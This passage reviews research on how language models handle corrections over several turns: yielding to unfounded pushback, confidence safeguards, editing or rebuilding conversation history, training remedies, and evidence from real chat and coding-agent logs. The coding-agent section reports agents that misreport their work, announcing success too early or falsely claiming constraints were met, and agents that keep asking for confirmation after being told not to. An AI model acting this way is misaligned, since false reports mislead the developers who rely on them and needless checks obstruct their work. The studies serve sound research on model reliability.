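*Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested nine models that reason before they answer, asking each one 700 four-option questions. Whenever a model's first answer was right, the researchers followed it with eight unfounded challenges in random order, including simple doubt, claims of expertise and emotional complaints. The table shows results for five of the models.

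| Model | Right first answers | Never changed | Average accuracy over eight rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 621 | 95% | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 578 | 94% | 98.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 640 | 84% | 96.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 643 | 60% | 89.9% |
| Claude 4.5 | 664 | 48% | 86.3% |

GPT-4o, which does not produce a reasoning trace, averaged 91.5% in an earlier study with the same method. Li and colleagues compared the models by a score that penalises early failures,

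Σ *sᵢγⁱ*,

where *sᵢ* is 1 if answer *i* is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *γ* is less than one half. If *γ* is 0.4, an error at *i* = 1 costs 0.4, while errors at every later point together cost less than 0.27. Eight of the nine reasoning models scored significantly higher than GPT-4o, by 0.12 to 0.40 standard deviations. Claude 4.5, which had the most right answers at the start, did not.

These improvements are small to moderate, and reasoning may not be the cause, since the newer models differ from GPT-4o in many other ways. Turning reasoning on and off in the same model would be a better test. A model's ability to solve problems is also a poor guide to whether it will resist mistaken corrections. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tested models on probability problems. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus were among the best performers, but they became highly vulnerable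 to error when the user gave a plausible but wrong justification.

Claude 4.5 abandoned 347 right answers at some point, but it later returned to many of them. In 173 of these cases, it was wrong for at least two rounds and then recovered, and in another 94 it switched between right and wrong at least three times. A user who stopped after one objection could therefore leave with a wrong answer that the model would have corrected in later rounds.

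Li and colleagues sorted the failures into five kinds:

- *Self-doubt* (338 cases) followed simple questioning or disagreement.
- *Social conformity* (337) followed appeals to experts or to other people's opinions, or a false show of agreement.
- *Emotional susceptibility* (278) followed rudeness or expressions of disappointment.
- *Reasoning fatigue* (239) consisted of unstable answers or late changes, whatever the message.
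- *Suggestion hijacking* (155) meant adopting a wrong answer that the user had proposed.

Most of these labels record which message came before the change, so they give little information about why the model changed its answer. The totals also understate the effect of suggestions, because only one of the eight messages belongs to that category, compared with three for social conformity. For every model, that one message produced the highest or second-highest rate of changed answers. Li and colleagues used instability to identify fatigue, so Claude's 94 cases of fatigue necessarily match its 94 unstable conversations. The match therefore does not confirm that Claude's reasoning degraded, as they claim.

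### Why a safeguard based on confidence failed

If models tend to be more confident when they are right, showing them their confidence scores could help them decide when to accept a correction. An earlier method, Confidence-Aware Response Generation, adds a confidence score to each previous answer in the conversation history. It had made non-reasoning models more consistent, so Li and colleagues tried it on reasoning models.

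Average accuracy was 98.5% without the method and 98.3% with it. When the researchers replaced the scores with random numbers between 0.5 and 1, accuracy was 98.9%. Accuracy had little room to improve, and differences this small could be due to chance, but the real scores gave no advantage.

The scores hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. A randomly chosen right answer had a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one only 54% of the time. Li and colleagues suggest that writing a long justification makes a model overconfident. The formula may also inflate the scores. It takes the geometric mean of the token probabilities in a closing statement such as "The correct answer: B", and most of those tokens are nearly certain because the prompt prescribes them. If the letter has a probability of only 0.5 and the other four tokens have a probability of 1, the score is still 0.5^(1/5),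 or 87%. The formula cannot be the whole explanation, since the same method worked on ordinary models.

The model changed its least confident right answers somewhat more often, 8.8% of the time, so the scores slightly helped predict which right answers would change. But a low score would give the model more reason to doubt the right answers it was already most likely to change.

### Separating attachment from sensitivity to criticism

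A model's final confidence depends on both its tendency to keep its first answer and its response to the objection. Kumaran and colleagues (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) separated the two in the latitude test by hiding the first answer in some trials and giving no advice in others. They compared Gemma 3 12B's confidence with the value from Bayes' rule.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
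|---|---|---|
| None | 0 points | 21 points too high |
| Opposing | 30 points too low | 9 points too high |

Seeing its own answer made the model overconfident, and opposing advice alone made it underconfident. When both were present, as in an ordinary conversation, the errors partly cancelled and the result looked almost reasonable. Without the condition that hid the model's answer, the test would not have shown how large both errors were.

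In a simple test, the model had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its right answer with the wrong one. The model changed the planted wrong answer 74.5% of the time but its own right answer only 8.8% of the time, so it must have processed the question again rather than just copying the earlier answer.

Gemma's tendency to keep a visible answer also seemed to depend on whether the answer was presented as its own. When the researchers said that the visible answer came from another model, Gemma changed it 33.2% of the time, about as often as when the answer was hidden (31.3%). This conflicts with Ni's finding that the model was just as likely to keep a right answer when the reasoning appeared to be someone else's. The results may differ because Ni's model saw a worked solution, which is evidence regardless of who wrote it, while Gemma saw only the letter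 of an answer.

### Training for steadiness and receptiveness

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tried to train models both to resist mistaken corrections and to accept correct ones. They had two small models debate trivia questions and generated several replies at each turn. A reply scored higher if it was right and if it led to more right answers later in the debate. They then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies, using only examples of resisting, only examples of accepting, or an equal mix. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 70B.

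| Training | False claims adopted | Accuracy before doubt | Accuracy after doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 73.1% | 40.1% |
| Accepting only | 85.8% | 65.2% | 55.7% |
| Resisting only | 15.1% | 43.9% | 43.5% |
| Balanced | 22.7% | 73.2% | 73.4% |

Resistance training alone nearly eliminated the drop in accuracy after doubt, but the model was much less accurate before any doubt was expressed, and its results varied greatly between training runs. Balanced training kept the original accuracy. On a separate set in which half the messages were helpful and half were misleading, it raised the average accuracy of three models from 48.9% to 63.9%. That set came from the same kind of debate as the training examples, so the gain may be smaller with real users.

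Ma and colleagues got less consistent results with four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Training Llama 3.1 8B to resist pressure lowered its rate of yielding on a fact-checking task by 32.9 points, but also lowered its use of accurate reference notes by 53.7 points. Training models both to resist pressure and to use accurate notes improved both skills in 9 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. Qwen3-8B, which had yielded least before training, did worst. Training it only to resist pressure made it yield more often on all four datasets.

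Training can lower the yield rate without lowering the correction rate, but it does not do so reliably. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) proposes a separate reward term for each aim. Its formal definition of responding to evidence requires only that the model's output differ when the evidence does, so a change in the wrong direction would also meet the definition.

### Whether resistance and yielding share one cause

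Shapira and colleagues argue that sycophancy is part of a general tendency to update on whatever the conversation contains. If models yielded to win the user's approval, they should yield less when the user cannot see the answer. The researchers told recent GPT and Claude models that only an independent grader would see their answers, but this made little difference to how much they yielded. Training for approval could still have created a habit that persists when the user cannot see the answer.

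More direct evidence comes from two small open models, in which the researchers set to zero 1,000 weights, out of billions, that contributed to yielding. The models then yielded less and performed about as well as before on general tasks, but they also accepted fewer accurate corrections from credible sources. When the researchers selected weights again using only examples with credible sources, about a third were the same. Repeating the original selection with different examples gave an overlap of 70 to 85%, so yielding and accepting credible corrections seem to share only part of their mechanism.

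Ma and colleagues also found that, of the 50 neurons most involved in yielding in their models, 32 to 45 were among the 50 most involved in using evidence. But they identified both groups by comparing conversations with and without a second message, so some of the shared neurons may respond to any follow-up. They also found that the two behaviours shifted the models' internal states in similar directions. Lee obtained a similar result but withdrew it after finding that randomly shuffled labels could produce one just as strong.

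Lee also trained a classifier on a model's internal states to tell which wrong answers the model would correct, then used it to predict which right answers the model would abandon. The classifier helped when replies were short, but when replies were long it did not improve on predictions from the model's initial confidence. Lee concludes that correcting wrong answers and abandoning right ones become distinct once a model has room to reason. However, the classifier used states from before the reply, so it might have failed on long replies simply because long reasoning makes the outcome harder to predict.

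The trade-off may be avoidable even if the mechanism is shared. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a model marks which parts of its input are unsupported opinion and which are information. The method then reduces the model's attention to the opinion and increases its attention to the information. When a user and a supplied text favored different answers, the model followed the text 58.2% of the time, up from 44.0%, and the user 5.5% of the time, down from 22.5%. However, the test counted the text's answer as correct even though the researchers had altered the text to be false. The test also did not include users who correct a wrong answer without giving evidence, and the method would presumably make a model ignore them too.

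The two sides partly explain different things. Shapira and colleagues and Ma and colleagues compare accepting a bad correction with accepting a good one, and their evidence for a partly shared mechanism is fairly strong in small models. Kumaran and colleagues compare reacting to criticism with holding on to an earlier answer, which seem to be separate. A model could have a general sensitivity to new claims and a separate tendency to keep its earlier answers. That would explain why GPT-4o and Phi-4 were both stubborn and unsteady on the unsolvable questions.

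If so, weakening a model's attachment to its earlier answer would not reduce its sensitivity to opposing advice. Gemma changed its answer after opposing advice 39.2% of the time when it could see that answer and 85.0% when it could not. Removing a model's earlier replies may therefore help it correct its mistakes, but could also make it more likely to abandon a right answer when given wrong advice.

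## Tests of remedies

A remedy can also test an explanation. If models misuse corrections because they reuse their earlier wrong text, removing that text should restore their performance. But most remedies change several things at once, so an improvement alone rarely identifies the cause. A remedy can succeed on one measure and fail on another. For example, Lin and colleagues' rollback instruction removed all measurable residue but left most answers wrong.

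### Editing the wrong answer

Users normally point out a mistake in a new message. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *In-Place Feedback*, tested having the user edit the model's answer instead. The user corrects the faulty sentence and deletes whatever depends on it, and the model continues from there. This removes the wrong step from the input, and the model does not have to rewrite the correct parts.

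To see exactly what changes after a correction, they used 573 logic-grid puzzles. A small example from their prompt has three houses in a row. Peter, Eric and Arnold live in them, and each drinks tea, water or milk. There are three clues:

1. Peter is in the second house.
2. Arnold is directly left of the water drinker.
3. The water drinker is directly left of the milk drinker.

Arnold must have the water drinker as his neighbor on the right, and Peter is in house 2, so Arnold must be in house 1. Peter therefore drinks water, Eric is in house 3 and drinks milk, and Arnold drinks tea.

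Suppose a model reads the second clue backwards and puts Arnold directly to the right of the water drinker. Its answer has Eric in house 1 and Arnold in house 3, although Peter and all three drinks are in the right place. The grid then has four right cells and two wrong ones. The user replies that the name in house 1 is Arnold, not Eric. Choi and colleagues score the next answer in three ways:

- The *correctness-preserving ratio* is the share of right cells that stay right. If the model fixes the names but swaps two of the drinks, it keeps two of four, or 50%.
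- The *feedback acceptance ratio* is the share of cells named in the feedback that the model corrects. It is 100% here if the model puts Arnold in house 1.
- The *correction through reasoning ratio* is the share of the other wrong cells that the model corrects. The only one here is house 3, where Eric belongs. If the model leaves Arnold in both houses, the ratio is 0%.

With in-place feedback, an editor changes the sentence in the model's reasoning to put Arnold in house 1. The editor then deletes the sentences that relied on Arnold being in house 3, removes the final grid, and adds "Further reasoning:". When the model continues, it only has to find a house for Eric, and house 3 is the only one left. In the experiments, GPT-5 mini did the editing instead of a user.

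Choi and colleagues gave three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters up to ten attempts at each puzzle. In ordinary conversations, the models kept more than 90% of their correct cells throughout. But they adopted less of the feedback as the conversation went on, with the sharpest drop between turns 5 and 9, and the share of other errors they corrected eventually fell below 10%. Part of the decline in correcting other errors is expected, because models fix the easy ones first. Difficulty is a weaker explanation for the decline in adopting feedback, because the feedback supplied the correct value and the model only had to use it.

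To test whether the long history was responsible, the models generated the answers again with only the puzzle, the latest answer and the latest feedback in the input. Two of the three models then corrected more of the errors the feedback didn't mention, but the models also kept fewer of their right cells. The effect on adoption varied between models. A long history therefore seems to make models copy more text, whether it is right or wrong.

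Editing improved final accuracy for all three models. Each cell in the table gives two figures for the percentage correct after ten attempts, the first with ordinary messages and the second with edits.

| Task | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic grids (up to four cells corrected per turn) | 77.1 → 90.6 | 69.0 → 92.2 | 65.2 → 79.0 |
| GPQA without answer options | 27.0 → 53.2 | 46.0 → 69.0 | 43.7 → 61.9 |
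| Hardest MATH problems | 82.8 → 87.6 | 86.2 → 92.8 | 75.6 → 84.0 |

Edits also used 79.1% fewer tokens in total. The accuracy gains were smaller in larger models. After five attempts at GPQA, Llama 3.1 70B answered 53.2% of questions correctly with edits and 50.8% with messages, while Gemma 3 27B answered 58.7% correctly with edits and 51.6% with messages. On logic grids with only two corrected cells per turn, Llama 3.1 70B did slightly worse with edits.

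An edit removes the wrong step, puts the correction where the reasoning needs it, and saves the model from rewriting the rest. Two comparisons suggest that removing the wrong step matters. In one, the models received only their latest answer and up to three recent pieces of feedback. All three small models did slightly worse on GPQA than in ordinary conversations, so a shorter history did not help while the wrong answer was still there. In the other, the feedback identified the faulty part without explaining how to fix it. Edits still raised Qwen's GPQA score from 15.9% to 23.0% and Gemma's from 11.1% to 15.1%. These gains are only nine and five questions, but they fit the idea that removing wrong text helps even when the feedback does not include the right text.

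The main drawback is that the user has to find the error, know how to correct it, and recognise what depends on it. This is difficult even for a capable model. A judge rated only 40.6% of GPT-5 mini's edits to mathematics answers and 53.9% of its edits to logic grids as fully appropriate. In 39.9% of the logic-grid edits, the model left in text that it should have deleted. Careful users might therefore see larger gains than the experiments found, but users who do not know the answer may see none.

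In one study, 15 people who had written scientific papers improved summaries both by editing the model's answer and by sending it messages. They rated editing above messaging on every question, but preferred being able to choose between the two. Some first used messages to restructure the summary, then edited the details. Most commercial providers do not yet let users edit an answer and have the model continue from the middle of it.

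The feedback in the main experiments was always accurate. A mistaken edit could do more harm than a mistaken message, because the edit puts the error in text that looks like the model's own reasoning. Nam and colleagues found that models often copied wrong answers planted this way.

### Finding the faulty turn

Sometimes a user rejects a result without knowing which earlier misunderstanding led to it. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* introduces Loci, a method that keeps a list of the requirements an assistant has inferred and estimates which are wrong.

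In the paper's example, a user looking for a flight says "Not before 6 p.m.", but the assistant records that the flight must leave before 6 p.m. This rules out the flight the user wants, so every later proposal will be wrong. When the user rejects a proposal, Loci identifies, for each remaining flight, which recorded requirements would have to be wrong if the user wanted that flight.

The probability of each flight *x* is proportional to

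*p*₀(*x*) × *L*₁(*x*) × *L*₂(*x*) × … ,

where *p*₀(*x*) is its probability before the conversation. *Lᵢ*(*x*) is ρ if the flight meets requirement *i* and (1 − ρ)*q* if it does not. Here, ρ is the assumed probability that the assistant recorded a requirement correctly, and *q* is the probability that a mistake would have produced that particular requirement. The score for each requirement is the total probability of the flights that violate it.

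Suppose the assistant has recorded that the flight must leave before 6 p.m., be direct and cost under $300, and the user rejects the only flight that meets all three requirements. Three other flights remain, all equally likely at first. The calculation below uses ρ = 0.9 and *q* = 1.

| Flight | Requirements it violates | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Time | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 | 82% |
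| B | Direct, price | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 | 9% |
| C | Time, direct | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 | 9% |

The time requirement scores 91% because both A and C violate it. The direct-flight requirement scores 18% and the price requirement 9%. The scores add up to more than 100% because more than one requirement may be wrong.

Loci then compares the highest-scoring requirement's score with two thresholds. If the score is above the upper threshold, Loci deletes the requirement without asking the user. If it is below the lower one, the conversation continues unchanged. If it is between the two, the assistant asks the user to confirm the requirement, which adds one interaction but avoids deleting something valid.

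The test was a guessing game in which Llama 3.1 8B asked yes-or-no questions to identify an animal, food, object or place, and the same model also played the user. The measure was how many more questions, checks and wrong guesses the model made after its first wrong guess before it reached the right answer.

| Method of recovery | Additional interactions |
|---|---|
| Start again | 41.8 |
| Check each requirement, latest first | 20.2 |
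| Loci, always checking | 12.0 |
| Loci, always deleting | 11.1 |
| Loci, checking or deleting | 8.1 |

Starting again took many interactions because, unlike a fresh-start baseline, it discarded everything the user had said except the rejected guess. It took far fewer in dialogues about services such as hotels, where a single question could recover a lost requirement. There it averaged 3.2 interactions, compared with 2.6 for Loci.

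Llama 3.1 8B recovered in 41% fewer interactions on average with Loci's ranking than when it had to find and rank its own mistakes. The researchers suggest that the original misunderstanding also distorts the model's diagnosis. Alternatively, a small model may be worse at this task than an explicit calculation over every possible answer.

Like the truth maintenance systems of the 1970s, Loci stores requirements as separate entries that a program can delete. It succeeds largely because it gives the assistant a record that ordinary chat models do not have. The design is therefore promising for booking systems, but its success is only weak evidence about why a chat model keeps using a wrong draft.

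The method also assumes that the user wants one fixed item from a known list and confirms requirements reliably, so it would treat a change of mind as a mistake by the assistant. It would be worse if the user rejected the right item by mistake, because Loci gives any rejected item a probability of zero and could never return to it.

### Rebuilding the conversation

Most conversations have no list of possible answers. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) describes AC3, a system that edits the conversation history automatically before the model replies. It works in three steps:

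1. A second model, the analyzer, reads only the user's messages and writes a complete description of the task.
2. The analyzer compares the assistant's earlier replies with this description and lists what is right and wrong in them.
3. The system either adds the analysis to the conversation or, if the analyzer found a problem, replaces the conversation with the task description and the work it judged correct.

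The researchers tested AC3 on instructions that Laban and Hayashi had split into pieces, with GPT-5 mini as both assistant and analyzer. They kept the earlier conversation fixed and regenerated only the last answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. They chose conversations that the model had usually failed, so the scores are low and the gains are probably larger than normal.

| Input for the last answer | Arithmetic | Programming | Database queries |
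|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 60.0 | 15.8 | 4.0 |
| Full conversation plus analysis | 80.0 | 52.6 | 32.0 |
| Rebuilt conversation | 80.0 | 64.4 | 38.7 |
| User's messages only | 85.0 | 73.7 | 32.0 |

Rebuilding also helped in tests without this selection. GPT-5.4 mini's score on 107 database tasks rose from 56.1% to 75.7%, compared with 69.2% when the researchers only removed its replies. On 100 programming tasks, rebuilding raised the score from 83% to 92%.

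The second and third rows of the table help identify the cause. Both use the same kind of analysis, but only the second keeps the old replies in the input. Scores for programming and database queries were higher without those replies, so the replies may still do harm after another model has listed their errors. The evidence is limited because the difference in programming amounts to about two tasks. The arithmetic results are little help in identifying the cause, because the analyzer often solved the problem itself. In a larger test with other models, 47% of the arithmetic analyses contained the answer, and the rest produced no gain.

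More computation or a shorter history would not explain the improvement. When another model summarised the conversation faithfully at each turn, the score on the 107 database tasks fell from 56.1% to 53.3%, and with two summary calls per turn it fell to 47.7%. The summarising model identified no errors by the assistant in the 340 summaries examined, so the summaries would have passed the assistant's mistakes on.

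The assistant's replies could also mislead the analyzer. When the analyzer could see them while writing the task description, most of the benefit of adding its analysis disappeared. Scores fell from 80% to 40% in arithmetic, from 53% to 11% in programming and from 32% to 8% on database queries. Telling the analyzer to rely only on the user's requirements did not solve the problem. These results come from single runs on small sets, but they agree with Cheng and colleagues' finding that wrong drafts harm models that did not write them.

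To find which text was harmful, the researchers also took 111 passages from the assistant's replies in 30 conversations and generated the last answer with and without each one. Removing a passage raised accuracy by only 2 points on average. But removing any one of 16 passages changed accuracy by at least 25 points, up or down, compared with about 9 passages expected by chance. A few passages therefore seem to cause most of the harm.

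AC3 does not single out those passages. When it rebuilt the conversation in one check, it kept only 5 of 66 passages and none of the useful ones. Its success comes from restating the user's request and dropping most of what the assistant wrote, so its results leave the same doubt about the cause as those of the mediator that Liu, Zhu and colleagues tested.

Dropping replies can also remove information that the model needs. In simulated calls to a telephone company's support service, the results of technical checks appeared only in the assistant's turns. Three models solved 68% to 79% of these cases with the full conversation, none without their own replies, and 58% to 72% with the most cautious version of AC3. The differences between AC3 and the full conversation were within the margin of error, with no sign that AC3 helped.

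AC3 needs two or three extra model calls for each turn it analyzes. It also treats the user's messages as true. The experiments did not test what happens when a user wrongly corrects a right answer. In that case, the mistake would become part of the task description, and the analyzer might then list the right answer as an error.

### Training that makes models repeat themselves

Editing the history doesn't change the model, but training could change how it responds to a failed attempt. Some current training methods may be making the problem worse. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked models to try again after wrong answers, comparing models before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded them for a single answer to each question.

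After this training, models of every size the researchers tested gave fewer new answers. The share of attempts that produced a new answer fell from 38.0% to 15.4% in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and from 78.0% to 65.7% in one with 32 billion. The researchers also trained a small Qwen model this way. On about 70% of the questions it got wrong five times in a row, it gave the same answer every time.

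Their explanation is that the training concentrates a model's probability on fewer answers. If *p* is the probability of each possible answer, the chance that two independent attempts match is

Σ *p*².

If a model answers a question twice independently and has two equally likely answers, the chance that both attempts give the same answer is 50%. If one answer has a probability of 90% and the other 10%, the chance rises to 82%. A model can therefore repeat a wrong answer even without access to its earlier attempt. Repetition alone is poor evidence that the earlier answer influenced the later one, and deleting the earlier answer is a better test.

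Liu, Wang and colleagues then trained models over several turns, with "try again" as the only feedback. A correct answer earns a reward of γ*ᵗ*, where γ is less than 1 and *t* is the turn number, so earlier success earns more. The training can also subtract a penalty for repetition,

λ(1 − *E*/*T*),

where λ sets the size of the penalty, *E* is the number of different answers and *T* is the number of turns. A model that gives the same wrong answer five times loses 0.8λ, while one that gives five different answers loses nothing.

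This training raised success over several turns by up to 14% compared with training on single answers, without lowering accuracy on the first attempt. It needs only ordinary questions with known answers, so nobody has to collect real conversations or write detailed feedback.

The improvement shows that training affects how often models repeat themselves, but not that the models got better at judging corrections. During training, "try again" always meant that the answer was wrong, so the best response was always to change it. Real users sometimes doubt right answers, and a model that had learned to always change its answer could abandon right answers more often. The researchers did not measure how often this happened.

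### Learning from the complete instruction

Models do better when they receive a whole task at once, so *Found in Conversation* uses each model as its own teacher. One copy receives the complete instruction, and the other is trained to give similar answers when the instruction arrives in pieces.

The training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from example conversations to wait or ask for missing details, and to answer only when it has everything it needs. In the second, one copy of the model, the student, has a conversation of its own, while another copy, the teacher, receives all the details in a list and writes an answer. The training then compares the probabilities that the two copies give to each possible next token of the teacher's answer, and adjusts the student to reduce the difference, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

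The table shows accuracy on arithmetic problems before and after training.

| Model | Pieces over several turns | All pieces in one message |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.2 → 60.4 | 60.2 → 52.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.7 → 71.7 | 71.5 → 72.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.9 → 78.7 | 85.0 → 82.6 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 54.4 → 77.1 | 82.2 → 77.8 |
| Phi-4 14B | 61.2 → 82.4 | 89.4 → 88.0 |

After training, the models' scores in conversation were 92 to 100% of their original scores on a single message. The smallest model reached 100%, but this partly reflects a trade between the two skills, because it became worse at single messages. With a little more training, the models also improved greatly on database queries and software commands. This extra training took at most six hours on one A100, a graphics processor common in AI research.

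Attempts to make the models wait without training them worked much less well. The four methods tested were two kinds of instruction and two ways of having a judge decide whether the model had enough information. All four made Llama 3.1 8B worse, and one cut its accuracy to 4.4%. The best method raised Phi-4's score from 61.2% to 68.2%.

The stages of training help test Laban and Hayashi's explanation that models answer too early. The first stage, which teaches the model to wait, raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 44.7% to 55.6%, closing about 40% of the gap to its single-message score. It also made the model too reluctant to answer, so the 40% may understate the harm of early answers. The second stage closed the rest of the gap when the model practised with its own earlier turns, but the score reached only 60.0% when it practised with prewritten ones.

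The trained models usually wait before answering, so there are fewer wrong answers in the history to copy. These results therefore do not show that the models can set aside a wrong answer. A researcher could test for this ability by planting a wrong reply in a trained model's history and then correcting it.

*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) uses reinforcement learning toward a similar goal. It rewards the model for a correct answer, and also gives a higher reward when the original model would have been likely to give the same response to the complete instruction in a single message. The second reward draws the model away from what the conversation has made it likely to say. It relies on the single-message answer being better, so the researchers selected training problems for which it was.

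*Found in Conversation* tests corrections only in a small trial, in which the simulated user gave false values and later corrected them. For example, the user said that a pair of shoes cost $250, then changed the price to $320. The trained Llama 3.1 8B was right in 69.5% of these conversations, compared with 71.0% on the same 20 problems without the false values. The trial did not include the untrained model, so it does not show how much the training helped. The user's final value was also always right, so accepting every correction would not have lowered a model's score.

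## Evidence from real use

Most laboratory experiments use scripted or simulated corrections, while real users' complaints are often brief and vague, and concern things like essays, recipes and software. Studies of real conversations can show whether the same failures happen outside the laboratory, but they are much less reliable for estimating how often.

### Comments from real users

In September 2026, Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether users' comments help models improve faulty answers. They took 1,000 cases from ShareLM, an open collection of conversations between people and models. In each, the user had pointed out an error, asked for something missing, or rephrased the request. Two newer models then revised the answer, once with the user's comment and once with only a request to improve it. A third model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each revision dealt with the complaint.

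Without the comment, Gemini 3 Flash resolved 70% of the complaints, and the much smaller Qwen3-8B resolved 26%. With the comment, they resolved 89% and 53%. The paper also reports how many complaints each model resolved only with the comment, which gives an approximate correction rate. Gemini failed to resolve about 300 complaints without the comment and resolved 215 of them (72%) with it. Qwen failed to resolve about 740 without the comment and resolved 274 of them (37%) with it.

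The exact percentages are uncertain. When annotators checked 63 of the judgements, their agreement with the judge was only 0.24 (1 would be perfect). The judge assessed whether the revision addressed the comment, so a model could get credit for following a mistaken comment.

The same paper's test with planted errors gave more reliable measurements, with agreement of 0.81. The test used 500 answers from a strong model to hard questions, mostly in programming, mathematics and logic. Gemini 3 Flash made four faulty versions of each answer (2,000 in all) by reversing a cause and its effect, leaving out a crucial detail, swapping one name for another, or inverting a condition. The table shows the percentage of faults that each model fixed.

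| User's comment | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 49.2 |
| Says only that the answer is wrong | 89.7 | 59.5 |
| Identifies the problem | 92.8 | 65.9 |
| Explains how to fix it | 95.6 | 80.8 |

(The two middle rows cover a sample of 400 answers. Elsewhere, the paper gives 42.7% and 77.9% as Qwen's scores with no comment and with a full explanation.)

These results look much better than those in *Feedback Friction*, where models stayed below the attainable score even after ten rounds of accurate feedback. One reason is that the tasks here were easier. Each answer was right except for one small change, and Gemini could usually find the error by itself. In *Feedback Friction*, the model often had to solve a problem that it rarely solved without help.

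The comments also revealed more than those in *Feedback Friction*, which hid the final answer. The most detailed ones explained how to fix the error. When the comment said only that the answer was wrong, Gemini's gain shrank from about 9 points to 3, and Qwen's from 32 to 10.

The natural cases leave out many changes of mind because a separate model removed comments that reflected one user's preferences, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan. It kept 47.9% of the comments it examined. The results therefore mainly concern errors and omissions, not the changed requests that models handled poorly in other experiments. The revising models also had not written the faulty answers themselves, which may have made it easier for them to change those answers.

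### The replies that users received

Don-Yehiya and colleagues had new models revise old answers, so their results don't show whether the original users got what they wanted. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked at the next replies in the real conversations. Their data came from LMSYS, where people mostly compared models, and WildChat, where people used GPT models for everyday tasks.

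A scoring model took each user's complaint into account and compared the answer that prompted it with the model's next reply. The next reply scored higher 58% of the time in LMSYS and 74% in WildChat. If the complaints had made no difference, it would have scored higher about 50% of the time. Many users therefore complained and got a reply that was no better, but these models were from about 2023, mainly Vicuna-13B and early versions of GPT.

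Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini answer the LMSYS requests again. Its answers that used the complaint won only 48% of comparisons with answers it wrote from scratch, which made user feedback seem like a poor source of training data. Don-Yehiya and colleagues think judging errors partly explain this result. In natural cases where only the revision with the comment had resolved the complaint, their judge preferred that revision just 34% of the time for Gemini and 54% for Qwen. Unreliable labels for natural cases may explain some of these apparent mistakes. But the labels were better for planted faults, and when Gemini revised those, the judge still preferred the right revision in only 54.6% of such cases.

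### Corrections in coding sessions

Coding agents are models that edit files and run commands, usually while a developer steers them over several turns. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public software projects. In sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns. They interrupted it in another 4.5%. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3%.

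Despite the frequent corrections, 87.5% of sessions scored at least 50 when a model rated their success from 0 to 100. The most common kind of user was an "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal but corrects the details, so much of the pushback may be an ordinary way of working rather than a sign of failure.

Interruptions are also a poor measure of failure. According to *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of research by Anthropic, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to 9% as they gained experience. Experienced users also let the agent act without approval more often, so they may have switched from checking each step in advance to stepping in when something looked wrong.

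Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined what went wrong in 20,574 sessions, including sessions from an earlier release of the SWE-chat data. They used GPT-5.4 to find episodes in which a developer's message showed that the agent had departed from what the developer asked for or meant. A second check removed almost half of these episodes because the conversation did not support them, leaving 16,118. Two experts judged 93% of a sample of the remaining episodes to be genuine.

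Tang and colleagues found about 5 breakdowns per 100 user turns in command-line sessions and 13 in code-editor sessions. Baumann and colleagues found pushback in roughly 46 of every 100 turns, also in command-line sessions. The results differ largely because Tang and colleagues counted each breakdown once, even if the developer complained about it several times, and required clear evidence that the agent was at fault.

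In 38.3% of the episodes, the agent had violated an explicit constraint. Some agents, for example, kept asking for confirmation after the developer had repeatedly told them not to. In 27.0%, the agent had misread what the developer wanted, and in 22.6% it had misreported its own work, typically by announcing success too early. (An episode could belong to more than one group.)

In about 1,000 episodes, or 6%, the agent violated a developer's constraint and falsely reported that it had met it. This is the closest measure in the logs of how often a model acknowledges an instruction without carrying it out. However, many of the constraints were probably part of the original request, so neither this figure nor the 38.3% measures how often corrections fail.

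Tang and colleagues attributed 4.3% of the episodes to lost context and 36.5% to the agent failing to follow an instruction it had clearly received. This agrees with the laboratory evidence that forgetting is not the main problem. But the category for unfollowed instructions also served as a default when no more specific cause fitted, and the cause was unclear in another 26.9% of episodes. GPT-5.4's labels for causes matched the experts' only 72% of the time.

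The logs also rarely show whether the corrections worked, since only 1,504 episodes (9.3%) had a visible resolution. In 91.5% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, in 3.0% it fixed the problem unprompted, and in 5.5% the developer took over. The 91.5% leaves out episodes whose outcome is unknown, and developers are more likely to report a failure than to confirm a success, so it can't be read as the rate at which corrections work.

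Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user turn fell. The share involving violated constraints or false reports grew, while the share involving faulty code or wrong diagnoses shrank. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code more than following a developer's instructions, because working code is easier to test for. Changes in the agents and in the mix of users could also explain part of the trend.

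### Failures that leave no complaint

Chat logs contain corrections only for the failures that users pointed out. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) analysed 100,000 WildChat conversations and found that users gave no sign of a problem in 79% of the cases where the model had failed. When Potts and Sudhof replaced the old replies with ones from three recent models, there were far fewer failures, but most were still of this invisible kind.

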